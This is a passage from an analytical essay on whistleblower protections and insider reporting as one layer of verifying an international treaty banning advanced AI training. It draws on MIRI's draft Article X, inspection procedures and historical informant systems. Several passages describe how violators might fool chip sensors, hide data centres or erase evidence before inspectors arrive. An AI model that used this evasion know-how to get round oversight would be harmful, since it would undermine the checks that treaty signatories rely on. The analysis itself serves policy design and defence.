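Rose Gottemoeller, the US acting under secretary of state for arms control, took up Rotblat's idea in speeches in 2012. Bansak reports that she suggested phone sensors could help detect treaty violations, and he gives his own example of an app that could pick up the tremor of a nuclear test. She also imagined a government recruiting its citizens to help prove that it had no missiles hidden in the woods. These citizens would help an honest government demonstrate its compliance, whereas Rotblat had wanted citizens to expose a government that was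 cheating.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), whose expert contributors included US officials, dropped the duty. It redefined societal verification as states and international organisations using information that individuals and expert communities produce. In its opening example, a blogger posts a satellite image of a new building and specialists discuss what it might be. The report rejects relying on citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". Gastelum's *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* likewise defines the term by the data the public produces.

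Bryan Lee, a member of the group behind the 2014 report, had doubts about involving the general public at all. In WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, he warned that messages on social networks are not anonymous and that states control the gateways to the internet. He preferred to ask selected experts for help.

In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) objects that this newer practice has abandoned the purpose of the original. She argues that states have co-opted it to serve US and Western interests and that it does little to reduce nuclear danger. Her later article with Glaser and Mian explains that this happens because most of the analysts and money are in the United States and Western Europe, so analysts tend to examine countries that Western governments already suspect.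 For Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, an advocate of Rotblat's vision would want citizens to hold their own governments to account.

Her criticism raises a problem for any scheme that relies on insiders. If Chinese engineers believed that the verifying body mainly served Washington, reporting to it would feel like spying for a rival. The criticism does not make the satellite analysts' findings wrong, though, and a government that is hiding something has reason to dislike the analysts whatever their motives.

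### Why states have not adopted it

States could have adopted Rotblat's idea in 2017, when they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A UN working group had listed citizen reporting as a possible measure in 2015. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) argued that reports by scientists, technicians and ordinary citizens would benefit any system of nuclear verification, and would be especially important for exposing weapons research. Research would also be among the hardest violations of an AI agreement to detect. A "Rotblat clause" was proposed during the talks to set out how people could report and how states would protect them, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

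The failure is weaker evidence against the idea than it might seem. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian record it but give no reason for it, and the conference received a non-governmental working paper on the subject only on 22 June, about two weeks before adopting the treaty. The negotiating countries had no nuclear weapons to hide. Mian and colleagues noted that all but seven of the 130 already had comprehensive inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they may have seen little need for another system. They also left the details of disarmament for later. According to Patton, Philippe and Mian's *Fit for Purpose* (2019), the treaty requires its members to designate a "competent international authority" to negotiate and verify the elimination of weapons programmes.

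The nuclear-armed states, which did not take part, have stronger reasons to refuse. Portnoy thought the most persistent criticism was that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal. Both superpowers had severe laws against revealing security information, and he doubted that repealing them would protect anyone from informal repression or being shunned by neighbours. Many countries lack even the beginnings of a suitable legal system. Lee blames corruption, entrenched interests and immature courts for most states' failure to pass or enforce basic whistleblower laws for companies.

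Governments can also object that a whistleblower might reveal too much. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that verification, including societal verification, could accidentally pass weapon design information to a country without nuclear weapons. An untrained citizen may not know which details are dangerous. An AI researcher who copied a model to prove that it existed would create a similar danger.

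States have so far managed without a legal duty to report. Rotblat thought that technical verification was good enough to reduce nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size, and that only complete abolition required citizens' help. The nuclear powers have never agreed to abolition. A treaty banning advanced AI training outright would need verification nearly as strict as Rotblat thought abolition required, and would need it from the first day, because a single undetected project might be enough to produce the superintelligence the treaty was meant to prevent.

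## The case for protected insiders as one layer of an AI treaty

Most designers of AI treaties would rely less on insiders than Rotblat did. They would also count chips, inspect data centres and let states spy on one another, so that the treaty does not depend on insiders reporting violations.

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view. They describe six layers for verifying an AI agreement. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They think each layer, if states fully built it, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's failures.

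### Why treaty designers want several layers

The hardware layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Precise monitoring might also require a sensor for every AI chip in every data centre, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. A whistleblower programme needs offices, lawyers and publicity, so states that signed an agreement in a crisis could open one long before the sensors were in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the methods it surveyed would need years of research. It singled out whistleblower programmes and interviews as methods that have strong precedents and could check many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to what a chip factory produces.

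Insiders would still be useful once the sensors worked, because fooling a sensor brings more people into the secret. A state might need engineers to find flaws in its chips, technicians to tamper with them, or a factory to swap in a compromised design. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally learn of a change to an existing design, since the change needs several approvals and the company tests the results for anomalies. A state could also hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before.

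How much insiders add depends on what the other layers already catch. Suppose, for illustration, that chip monitoring detects 90% of violations in declared data centres and that insiders would expose 30% of violations anywhere. If the two work independently, together they detect 93%, a gain of three percentage points over chip monitoring alone. Chip monitoring doesn't cover hidden data centres, but foreign intelligence might find 40% of the projects there. Adding the same insiders raises that to 58%, a gain of 18 points.

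The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because an operator who is careful about one thing tends to be careful about others. Suppose half of the hidden projects are careless, so that intelligence finds 70% of them and insiders expose 50%. The other half are careful, and each method catches only 10%. The averages are still 40% and 30%, but together the two methods now catch 52% of projects instead of the 58% they would catch if they were independent. More importantly, they catch 85% of the careless projects but only 19% of the careful ones, which are the greatest threat to a treaty against superintelligence.

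If automation leaves fewer people who could report violations, AI systems might do some of the reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this training but would need someone to do it, and that person could become a whistleblower.

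### What Article X would protect

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, which exists in two versions, would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues wrote one version for a coalition led by the United States and China. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an international agency with a larger governing council. The two versions protect whistleblowers in nearly the same words but have different rules for acting on their reports.

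Both cover employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with important information, as well as relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of her report. She must act in good faith and give credible information about a violation that someone has committed, attempted or planned. The article does not make her protection depend on whether inspectors later confirm the violation, whereas an SEC whistleblower gets an award only if her information leads to a successful case.

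Member states would have to prevent employers from retaliating against whistleblowers and refrain from retaliation themselves. Forbidden retaliation would include dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, cancelled visas and imprisonment. AI companies may also ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal company secrets, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Article X would make these terms void where they limit a protected report. An engineer could tell the verifying body about a forbidden training run, but the company could presumably still sue her for giving its code to a competitor.

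The verifying body would run secure reporting channels that people could use anonymously, and each state would set up its own channels connected to them. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation would violate the treaty.

States would also have to offer asylum or other humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, supply travel documents and arrange safe transit. Scher and colleagues included this because, in their view, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection rules that support it would protect a whistleblower from her own government. They cite two US precedents, a 1949 law that let the government admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other high-technology experts from the former Soviet Union. They are less sure about international refugee law,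 which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". States might have to amend it so that it clearly covers people persecuted for reporting an AI violation.

Mistreating a whistleblower would itself be a treaty violation. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. It could even recommend "protective actions", which in the draft include sabotage and military strikes. The ban on mistreatment could be valuable even when nobody can prove the original report, because a secret training run may leave little evidence but an engineer's family will know if she is in prison.

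The clause's strength, however, depends on the council. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council in the US–China version would at first consist of those two countries and would act by unanimous consensus. Each country would therefore have to agree to any penalty for its own treatment of a whistleblower.

Another weakness of that version is that it requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret state laboratory, the Chinese government would receive her report. Another clause allows the body to reveal her identity only when strictly necessary, so it could presumably remove her name. But if six people knew about the laboratory, the report's contents might identify her. The drafters could solve this by having the body withhold such reports from the accused government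 until an inspection is over. The *If Anyone Builds It* version lacks the sharing rule.

Article X also protects people who report to another member state instead of the verifying body. It would cover an engineer who took evidence of a violation to that state's embassy.

The article promises "incentives" but does not mention money. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that states could pay whistleblowers, but warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They raise this as a political problem and do not argue that payment would fail. In another note, they suggest offering researchers financial incentives as well as asylum.

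In the insider's inequality, Article X mainly reduces L, the loss she expects from reporting, and relies on her moral motive m to outweigh the loss that remains. Scher and colleagues think this could work because people inside a secret project may fear superintelligence. Such fear seems more likely in a guard or an accountant who discovers the project's purpose than in a researcher who joined it after the ban.

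### Giving employees a safe chance to speak

Article X requires secure channels but does not explain how to make them secure against a government that watches its own staff. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a camera above the sender's desk or spyware on her computer. Baker and colleagues conclude that closely watched employees need to speak to inspectors in person, in a building that the verifying body controls.

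Baker and colleagues would have the operator send relevant employees on regular visits, perhaps to an office near their workplace, because an employee who was the only one to go would give herself away. Every visit would last the same time, since an employee who stayed for an hour when her colleagues stayed for 20 minutes would attract suspicion.

These visits could not include everyone. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business AWS each have around 100,000 employees. If everyone in a company that size came for 20 minutes every three months, the 400,000 visits a year would occupy more than 80 full-time inspectors. On the same schedule, visits from 500 selected employees would take less than half of one inspector's time. Baker and colleagues accept that limiting visits to the most relevant staff would miss some people who know something.

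The operator might also lie about who the relevant staff are. The verifying body could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, check whether the team is about the usual size for its work, and ask visitors questions that anyone in their role should be able to answer. Sending impostors would be risky for the operator, because any of them could reveal the deception.

Employees who suspect nothing could still check the entries about their own work, and Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this without exposing company secrets. The operator loads the declaration, which might include training code and a record of how it divided its chips among projects, onto a single computer. The employee reads it while representatives of the body and the operator sit where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The body's representative can confirm that she is reading it,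 and the operator's can confirm that nobody is copying it. Because the operator cannot see which entries she looks at, it has less opportunity to intimidate her.

The operator could still show employees an accurate declaration and give inspectors a false one. To detect this, the body would take a cryptographic hash of the declaration on the computer. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash does not match that of the declaration given to inspectors, the body would know, without reading either version, that they differ.

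The final feature addresses governments' fear that the visits would be a cover for espionage. The two sides would limit what a whistleblower may hand over and would also agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. If an inspector pressed employees for trade secrets, the employees could tell their employer.

This safeguard has a drawback, because employees can also tell their employer what the inspectors seem to suspect. If an inspector asked five people about the same locked room, the operator might empty it the next day. The verifying body would do better to ask everyone it interviews the same questions.

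A more basic limitation is that the visits require a list of employees, which a government will not supply for a laboratory it denies having. Visits can expose such a laboratory only through people who also work for a known organisation, such as a chip supplier or a company that lends out its technicians.

### From a report to an inspection

A hypothetical case shows how such visits could lead to an inspection under the If Anyone Builds It draft. A technician at a declared data centre sometimes repairs machines in a warehouse outside the city. She has counted 60 servers there with eight H100s each. That makes 480 chips, 30 times the number allowed outside a declared facility. Running continuously, they could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 days.

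At her next visit to the verifying body's office, she checks her employer's declared sites and does not find the warehouse. She gives the inspector the address, the number of servers and two serial numbers, and leaves after 20 minutes like everyone else.

She may have had to wait too long for that visit. If visits are every three months, someone who discovers a violation on a random day will wait 45 days on average, nearly twice as long as the training run would take. Monthly visits would cut the average wait to 15 days. She could also report through an anonymous website, which Baker and colleagues think may be safe enough for people whom nobody is watching closely.

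The body would then check her report against other evidence. The draft requires it to track new AI chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster, so it can look up the two serial numbers. If the records show those chips at a university 300 kilometres away, her report becomes much more credible. The owner could hardly claim to have moved them legally, because states must give 14 days' notice before chips move. The owner could not dismiss them as scrap either, because broken chips count as working until the body certifies their destruction. Member states could also examine the warehouse with their own satellites, which is much easier than searching the whole country for a cluster of this size.

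The body could ask the government for an explanation. Under the draft's dispute procedure, the government would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. Five days may be suitable for an odd entry in the register, but it is long enough to empty a warehouse. A member state could instead request a challenge inspection immediately.

The Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, approval takes a majority of eight on a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No country has a veto. Under the US–China version, the council must reach consensus, so if the warehouse were in China, China could block the inspection.

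Baker and colleagues point out that other states could presume a violation if a government used its veto, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation when a state refuses to cooperate. But the veto would not prove a violation, since the government might be protecting unrelated military secrets in the warehouse.

Once the body calls the inspection, the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accused and the accusing state must have approved the inspection team, so the draft calls for lists of acceptable inspectors in advance. Getting 60 servers past the officials outside would be difficult, but 24 hours is plenty of time to erase them. The inspectors would probably find the chips without learning what they had computed. That would be enough in this case, because the undeclared cluster is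 itself a violation. If the case were banned research on eight chips, most of the evidence would be files, which could be gone before the inspectors arrived.

Each country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The body could not test every report this way, so it would need good supporting evidence before using an inspection. The limit also makes it harder to protect the technician. If inspectors drive straight to a warehouse that only a dozen people know about, the operator will have a short list of suspects. The inspectors could disguise their source by also inspecting two unrelated sites that day, but this would use three of the 20 inspections.

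MIRI modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. Strong inspection rules may therefore matter less than whether any government is willing to accuse another.

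### Interviews and national intelligence

Whistleblowing is one of three layers that rely on people for information. Baker and colleagues compare it with the other two, interviews and intelligence work, which depend on different kinds of cooperation and fail for different reasons.

| | Whistleblowing | Interviews | National intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a violation comes to light | An insider decides to report it | An employee reveals it by accident or contradicts a colleague | An agency recruits a source, intercepts messages or breaks into computers |
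| Is the accused government's cooperation needed? | No, but regular visits depend on it | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | The people involved may be few and loyal | They may lie convincingly | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

An interview can expose a violation even when nobody present wants to report it. For example, two technicians might give different accounts of where they worked last month. Baker and colleagues would combine interviews with the visits, so that willing employees could report violations and interviewers could notice mistakes made by those unwilling to report.

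Under the US–China draft, American and Chinese officials would question researchers, and the researcher's home state could supervise to prevent misconduct. Supervision would protect researchers from foreign interrogators, but few people would report their own government while one of its officials was listening. States that accepted these interviews would still need a separate, private channel for whistleblowers.

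Better lie detection would make interviews more useful. Scher suggests that governments pay for research into it, since even an unreliable signal might show where to investigate further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies do not need the accused government's permission to investigate. Baker and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. They would still leave spying to states, because an international body with its own spies would be a new danger to all its members. A small country would then have to trust the United States and China to catch each other's violations. A whistleblower's report to the verifying body could be easier for other members to accept, especially if inspectors confirm it.

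Scher expects AI research to be harder for intelligence agencies to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a noticeable physical presence. An agency could use one insider's report to decide where to focus its own search.

### How much weight the layer can bear

Scher (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions and ranks whistleblowers first among the eight meant for covert projects. Next are two forms of intelligence gathering, one aimed at known high-risk targets and the other at unknown ones, followed by interviews. Sting operations are last. He bases this order on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and he does not rank all 28 mechanisms together. For companies that have declared themselves, he prefers automated methods, such as AI systems that search a company's code for forbidden research. He also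 considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and hard to misuse, though opponents of rewarded informing dispute this.

He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three human layers would be. They say whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and they do not know whether training, awards and asylum would persuade staff chosen for their loyalty.

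The two judgements are compatible because the best of eight methods could still miss most secret projects. Scher and Thiergart had been more confident in 2024, calling whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. All three works argue from precedent and from what a violation would require, and none reports a trial of such a programme.

The uncertainty matters most when nobody reports anything. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is running a secret project. If insiders would expose 30% of such projects within a year, a year without reports should lower its estimate only to about 15%. If they would expose 80%, the estimate should fall to about 5%. A confirmed report would be valuable in either case. But nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a government could not safely treat silence as a sign that its rival was complying.

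## The case against rewarded informing

Governments that can conclude little from a lack of reports will be tempted to recruit more informants. Civil-liberties opponents of rewarded informing do not dispute that this would expose some violations, but they worry about the other people it would affect, such as a colleague who is wrongly accused or a researcher who drops a lawful project because it might look suspicious. No such programme exists for AI yet, so most of their evidence comes from older systems of informing, only some of which offered rewards.

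### Informing for profit in England

For about 600 years, England let private people enforce some of its laws for money. A common informer was someone with no personal stake in an offence who sued the offender for a penalty and kept some or all of it. Lionel Heald, the member of Parliament who proposed abolishing the practice, gave a fourteenth-century example (Hansard, 1951). England then had no police or local inspectors, so the Crown relied on informers to report country fairs that broke the rules. A sixteenth-century vagrancy law went much further, letting anyone who reported a person for idleness keep that person as a slave for two years.

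The profits attracted people who cared nothing for the law. *Qui Tam and Penal Actions and Common Informers* (2019) describes informers who arranged an arrest for a Saturday evening, demanded a large sum for agreeing to bail and then dropped the charges. Heald told the Commons about a man who realised he could sue under the Sunday observance laws and persuaded people to pay him to leave them alone, in some cases as much as £300 a year. He reportedly made thousands of pounds a year. Parliament ended the practice in June 1951 with the *Common Informers Act*. By then so many laws contained reward clauses that the drafters listed 46 and missed a 47th, which the Commons added, according to Hansard's record of a debate that May.

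Viscount Simon, who presented the bill in the House of Lords, argued, as Rotblat later would, that citizens should do their duty without payment. According to Hansard, he said that the practice at its worst was "almost indistinguishable from black-mail".

The blackmail, however, depended more on the informer's power to sue than on his reward. Heald considered letting informers keep suing but giving the whole penalty to the Crown. He rejected the idea because an informer could still threaten to sue and take money for not doing so. An SEC whistleblower has no such power to sue. She could still threaten to report her employer, but she could not guarantee that the agency would act, or that it would stay away if the employer paid her.

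Simon conceded that common informers had been justified when there was no efficient police force, and might be justified where the authorities refused to prosecute certain people out of favouritism or fear. A secret state AI project would meet both conditions, because the verifying body would have no police in the country and the government would be unlikely to prosecute its own laboratory. His argument gives less support to rewards for reporting a private company in a country with honest regulators.

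England's experience is also a warning against relying on courts and a free press to prevent abuse. Britain had both in 1951, but the man with the Sunday business did most of his work privately, so neither could see it.

### Grudges with and without rewards

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, relied heavily on ordinary people who volunteered accusations. Gellately, in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), reports that several historians consider these volunteers crucial to the everyday terror. Other historians objected that this shifted the blame from the Gestapo to ordinary Germans. According to *Murder Denunciation and Criminal Policing in Weimar Berlin* (2006), most historians now accept that the state was powerful but depended on help from a significant minority.

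These volunteers show that people will inform without a reward. Bergemann's *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017) compares informing with and without an incentive in two much older cases. In the first decades of the Spanish Inquisition, Jewish converts to Christianity and their descendants were suspected of practising Judaism in secret. The inquisitors promised to spare them trial and burning if they confessed and denounced others within about 30 days. In 1500 the inquisitors dropped the promise but kept inviting denunciations. Bergemann studied 554 complaints from one Spanish diocese, leaving out 86 by Jews, whom the promise had not covered.

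His second case is Russia between 1613 and 1649, where subjects were supposed to report any treason against the tsar. Free people gained nothing from the authorities by reporting, but prisoners believed a report might get them out of jail. Bergemann compared 177 denunciations by prisoners with 234 by free people.

| Share of denunciations, after Bergemann | With an incentive | Without an incentive |
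|---|---|---|
| Spain: accused someone from the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Spain: accused more than one person | 23% | 13% |
| Spain: accused someone who had died | 25% | 5% |
| Russia: accused someone from the same region | 81% | 88% |
| Russia: accused more than one person | 18% | 3% |
| Russia: never named the person accused | 32% | 7% |

People with an incentive tried to please the authorities, so they accused more people, including strangers and the dead. Those without one more often accused a single person who lived nearby. Bergemann concludes that the people without an incentive used the authorities to harm rivals. Among the Russians who later admitted to lying and gave a reason, 18% of the free people but only 2% of the prisoners cited spite, although Bergemann doubts how reliable such explanations are.

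People in both countries informed for private ends with or without an incentive, and incentives mainly changed what those ends were. This weakens the claim that rewards corrupt an otherwise public-spirited act. It also weakens the case for Rotblat's unpaid duty to report, since a ban on rewards would not keep out people with grudges. Bergemann argues that repression works best without incentives, because the state then needs fewer police and people blame their neighbours instead of the government. The Gestapo had about one officer for every 10,000 residents, whereas the Soviet secret police, which pressured people to inform, had one for every 500.

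Neither of the incentives Bergemann describes was money, though. A Spaniard trying to avoid being burned at the stake and a Russian trying to leave prison were more desperate than an engineer hoping for an award, and prisoners may have been more willing to lie in the first place. The accused also had little chance to defend themselves. Inquisitors in Valencia convicted 99.4% of the people they tried and never told defendants exactly what they were accused of.

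Gellately, in *Denunciation as a subject of historical research*, notes that it is difficult to separate denunciation from similar conduct such as American whistleblowing. One difference is in what people report. The denunciations Bergemann describes tend to concern victimless crimes, often a remark that shows disagreement with the state or the church. A report of an unregistered AI cluster concerns physical equipment, so even if a technician reports three hidden servers because she hates her supervisor, inspectors can still check the serial numbers. A verifying body could therefore reduce the harm from grudges by paying for information about sites and chips and never for names.

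It could not remove the harm entirely, because someone must be responsible for the servers. Article X of MIRI's draft would protect the technician, but it has no provision for a fair trial for her supervisor. If she reported a project in a country without independent courts, the supervisor would depend on the goodwill of the government that punished him. Supporters of rewards could answer this by adding rights for the accused to the treaty.

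### What informers did to East Germany

Even an accurate system of informing may damage trust among people nobody accuses. The most detailed measurements come from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) investigates whether people who had lived among more Stasi informers fared worse after German reunification. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor. Lichter and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. Neighbouring counties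 on opposite sides of a district border could thus have similar economies and the same laws but different numbers of informers.

The researchers compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that local peculiarities, such as an unusually rebellious town, would not distort the result. They assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell and followed them in a household survey until 2010, even if they moved.

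Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the average county's population, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. Lichter and colleagues report the effect of increasing this share by one standard deviation, or 0.14 percentage points, which is about one extra informer for every 700 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers, after Lichter and colleagues |
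|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

The drop in income is about as large as the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling. Lichter and colleagues also checked data from the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, and found no sign that the counties with more informers had already differed in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment. In the journal version of the study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) also find a lasting loss of trust.

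The method is limited by how little the district borders added to differences in informer density. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border differed by 0.149 percentage points, while neighbours within the same district differed by 0.121. The estimates therefore depend on how well the researchers isolated the small additional difference.

More importantly for AI, the study measures the Stasi as a whole and cannot separate the informing itself from what the Stasi did with the reports. The Stasi used them to imprison people, keep students out of university and ruin reputations with distorted stories. It also chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away, so its network was much closer to a set of recruited informants than to a whistleblower programme.

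The SEC also pays a much smaller share of the population than the Stasi recruited, a few dozen people a year in a country of roughly 340 million. But if there are 10,000 frontier AI researchers, a verifying body that recruited 38 of them as regular informants would match the average density of active informers in an East German county. The Stasi evidence is therefore a stronger argument against recruiting regular informants than against paying awards for single reports.

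### When the offence is a colleague's idea

Inspectors can check whether a cluster is registered, but whether research is forbidden may depend on what it could lead to. Scher uses "restricted research" for whatever an agreement would prohibit and deliberately leaves its boundaries open. He also acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

Suppose a researcher working on medical diagnosis finds a way to train her model with half the computation. Her work on diagnosis would be legal under MIRI's draft, but her method might also help train general-purpose AI. A colleague could sincerely believe that she has broken the law. A rival who wants her job could make the same accusation, and it would be hard to prove he was acting in bad faith.

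Bergemann's cases show how people use a vague offence. The Russian authorities never defined treason exactly, and they investigated drunken remarks about the tsar. The Spanish inquisitors were officially looking for secret Jewish practices, but they also punished people for swearing in anger. After the inquisitors stopped promising to protect those who denounced others, the share of complaints about Jewish practices fell from 46% to 27%, and people with other quarrels could still find something to report.

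A vague ban could also discourage lawful research, because an accusation can harm a scientist even if she is innocent. Suppose a lawful project is worth $30,000 to a researcher's career, but there is a 2% chance that someone will report her for it. If an investigation would cost her $1 million in lost work and reputation, her expected loss is $20,000 and she goes ahead. At $2 million, her expected loss rises to $40,000 and she drops the project.

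Researchers working outside their own country are more likely to be in the second position. Someone on an American H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave. MIRI's draft would stop a government from cancelling a whistleblower's visa, but it would not protect the visa of the person she accuses. Colleagues may also be quicker to suspect a foreigner. If they believe that China is running a secret project, they may find a Chinese-born researcher's ordinary call to a former classmate suspicious.

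An unfounded accusation can harm a foreign-born scientist even when no rewards or whistleblower programme are involved, and even in a country with independent courts. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several academics with concealing links to China and later dropped some of the cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

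Supporters of rewards could answer most of this by paying only for reports of facts that an inspector can check, such as unregistered chips or a training run above the legal limit. They could also let researchers find out in advance what is allowed. Scher suggests that organisations and researchers whose work is close to what is forbidden register their plans with the verifying body before starting. If approval also protected them from later accusations, the researcher with the diagnostic model would have little to fear from her rival.

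Both solutions have drawbacks. Some forbidden research would need only a few chips, so an award limited to large clusters would not expose it. Registration would cover such research, but only if scientists let officials review their ideas before trying them. A state would have to choose between missing some forbidden research and supervising much lawful research.

### Monitoring by inspectors

A verifying body that receives a report about a company will want evidence to check it against. Several of the verification methods Scher lists would collect such evidence continuously. He suggests that inspectors oversee monitoring software on the work devices of researchers who could plausibly do forbidden work. Companies and government agencies already use similar software, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. If researchers might evade the software, he would have them work in secure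 rooms without personal devices, while the body monitored network activity and recorded when they entered and left.

He would also let governments interview people close to a researcher and search financial records for signs of hiring or chip rentals. He considers lie detection another possibility, though he cites a scientific review that did not find polygraphs reliable for screening staff. He acknowledges that such methods could be misused for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

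Sting operations would intrude differently, because agents would pose as offenders. An agent might offer a researcher a job in a fictitious secret laboratory, or ask a chip owner to rent out unregistered machines. This could hinder real illicit projects, because neither an organiser nor a recruit would know whether the other was an agent. But a ban would leave many specialists looking for work, and an agent who offered one of them an enormous salary might draw into crime someone who would never have looked for an illicit project.

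A hostile government could send an agent who claimed to represent the verifying body, then arrest any whistleblower who gave him information. After a few arrests, employees might not trust the real inspectors either.

### Monitoring by employers

Rewards also give employers a reason to watch their staff. If engineers could earn millions by reporting their company, the company has more to gain from finding out who might do so. Even an innocent company may fear an expensive inspection.

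AI companies have used contracts to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from most of the agreements. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

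A treaty like MIRI's can cancel such terms more easily than it can stop an employer from investigating its staff. In February 2025 Meta said it had fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. Nothing suggests that they had reported a crime, but the records that show who spoke to a journalist could also show who contacted an inspector.

Monitoring software can raise the award needed to induce a report, as the inequality from the case for awards shows. Suppose an insider would lose $5 million if her employer identified her, and reporting carries a 20% chance of that. Her expected loss is $1 million, so with a possible award of $10 million and no moral motive, she needs a 10% chance of receiving it to break even. If monitoring software raises her risk of being identified to 60%, her expected loss becomes $3 million and she needs a 30% chance. If her chance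 of receiving the award stayed at 10%, the verifying body would have to triple it to $30 million to offset the software.

The East German study offers indirect evidence that surveillance deters people from reporting. Residents of counties with more informers were later less interested in politics and less likely to take part in it. If they were also less willing to approach an honest authority, a network of informants could reduce the number of genuine whistleblowers. Lichter and colleagues did not measure that willingness, and people's behaviour after a dictatorship may be a poor guide to how employees in an AI laboratory would behave.

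### Whether reports replace monitoring

Supporters of rewards reply that a voluntary report intrudes on far fewer people than constant monitoring, because inspectors can investigate the reported violation and leave everyone else alone. Monitoring software on the devices of 500 researchers would record more than 100,000 working days a year, nearly all of them with no violation.

This is a good argument if reports replace monitoring, but in Scher's plan they mostly would not. Whistleblowers are meant to expose secret projects, while the software is meant to monitor declared companies. A researcher at a declared company would have the software on her laptop, and her colleagues might earn an award by reporting her, so the reporting programme would add to the surveillance she is under.

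Insider reports are more likely to replace broad surveillance when agencies are searching for secret projects. Without such reports, intelligence agencies would have to look through the communications and finances of many people to find a few suspects. If an insider gives them an address, they can concentrate on that building. They might continue the wider search anyway, so the benefit to privacy depends on a rule that makes them stop.

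Declared companies could also monitor machines more and people less. The automated code review that Scher favours could flag only possible violations to inspectors, so no official would have to read everything an employee writes. He also notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Some intrusion would remain, because he also proposes screening what users ask AI models.

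States could write a treaty provision that exempts a company from monitoring software on staff devices, though not from checks on its chips, if it regularly sends its staff to meet privately with inspectors. The verifying body would then have to accept that a loyal team might do forbidden research on a few chips without anyone reporting it.

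## Do rewards produce more true reports?

The harm that opponents fear would be easier to accept if awards brought in many true reports that people would not make from conscience alone. Supporters claim that they do, and economists have tested parts of this claim on US fraud cases. No AI award programme exists to study, so conclusions about AI have to be extrapolated from fraud.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

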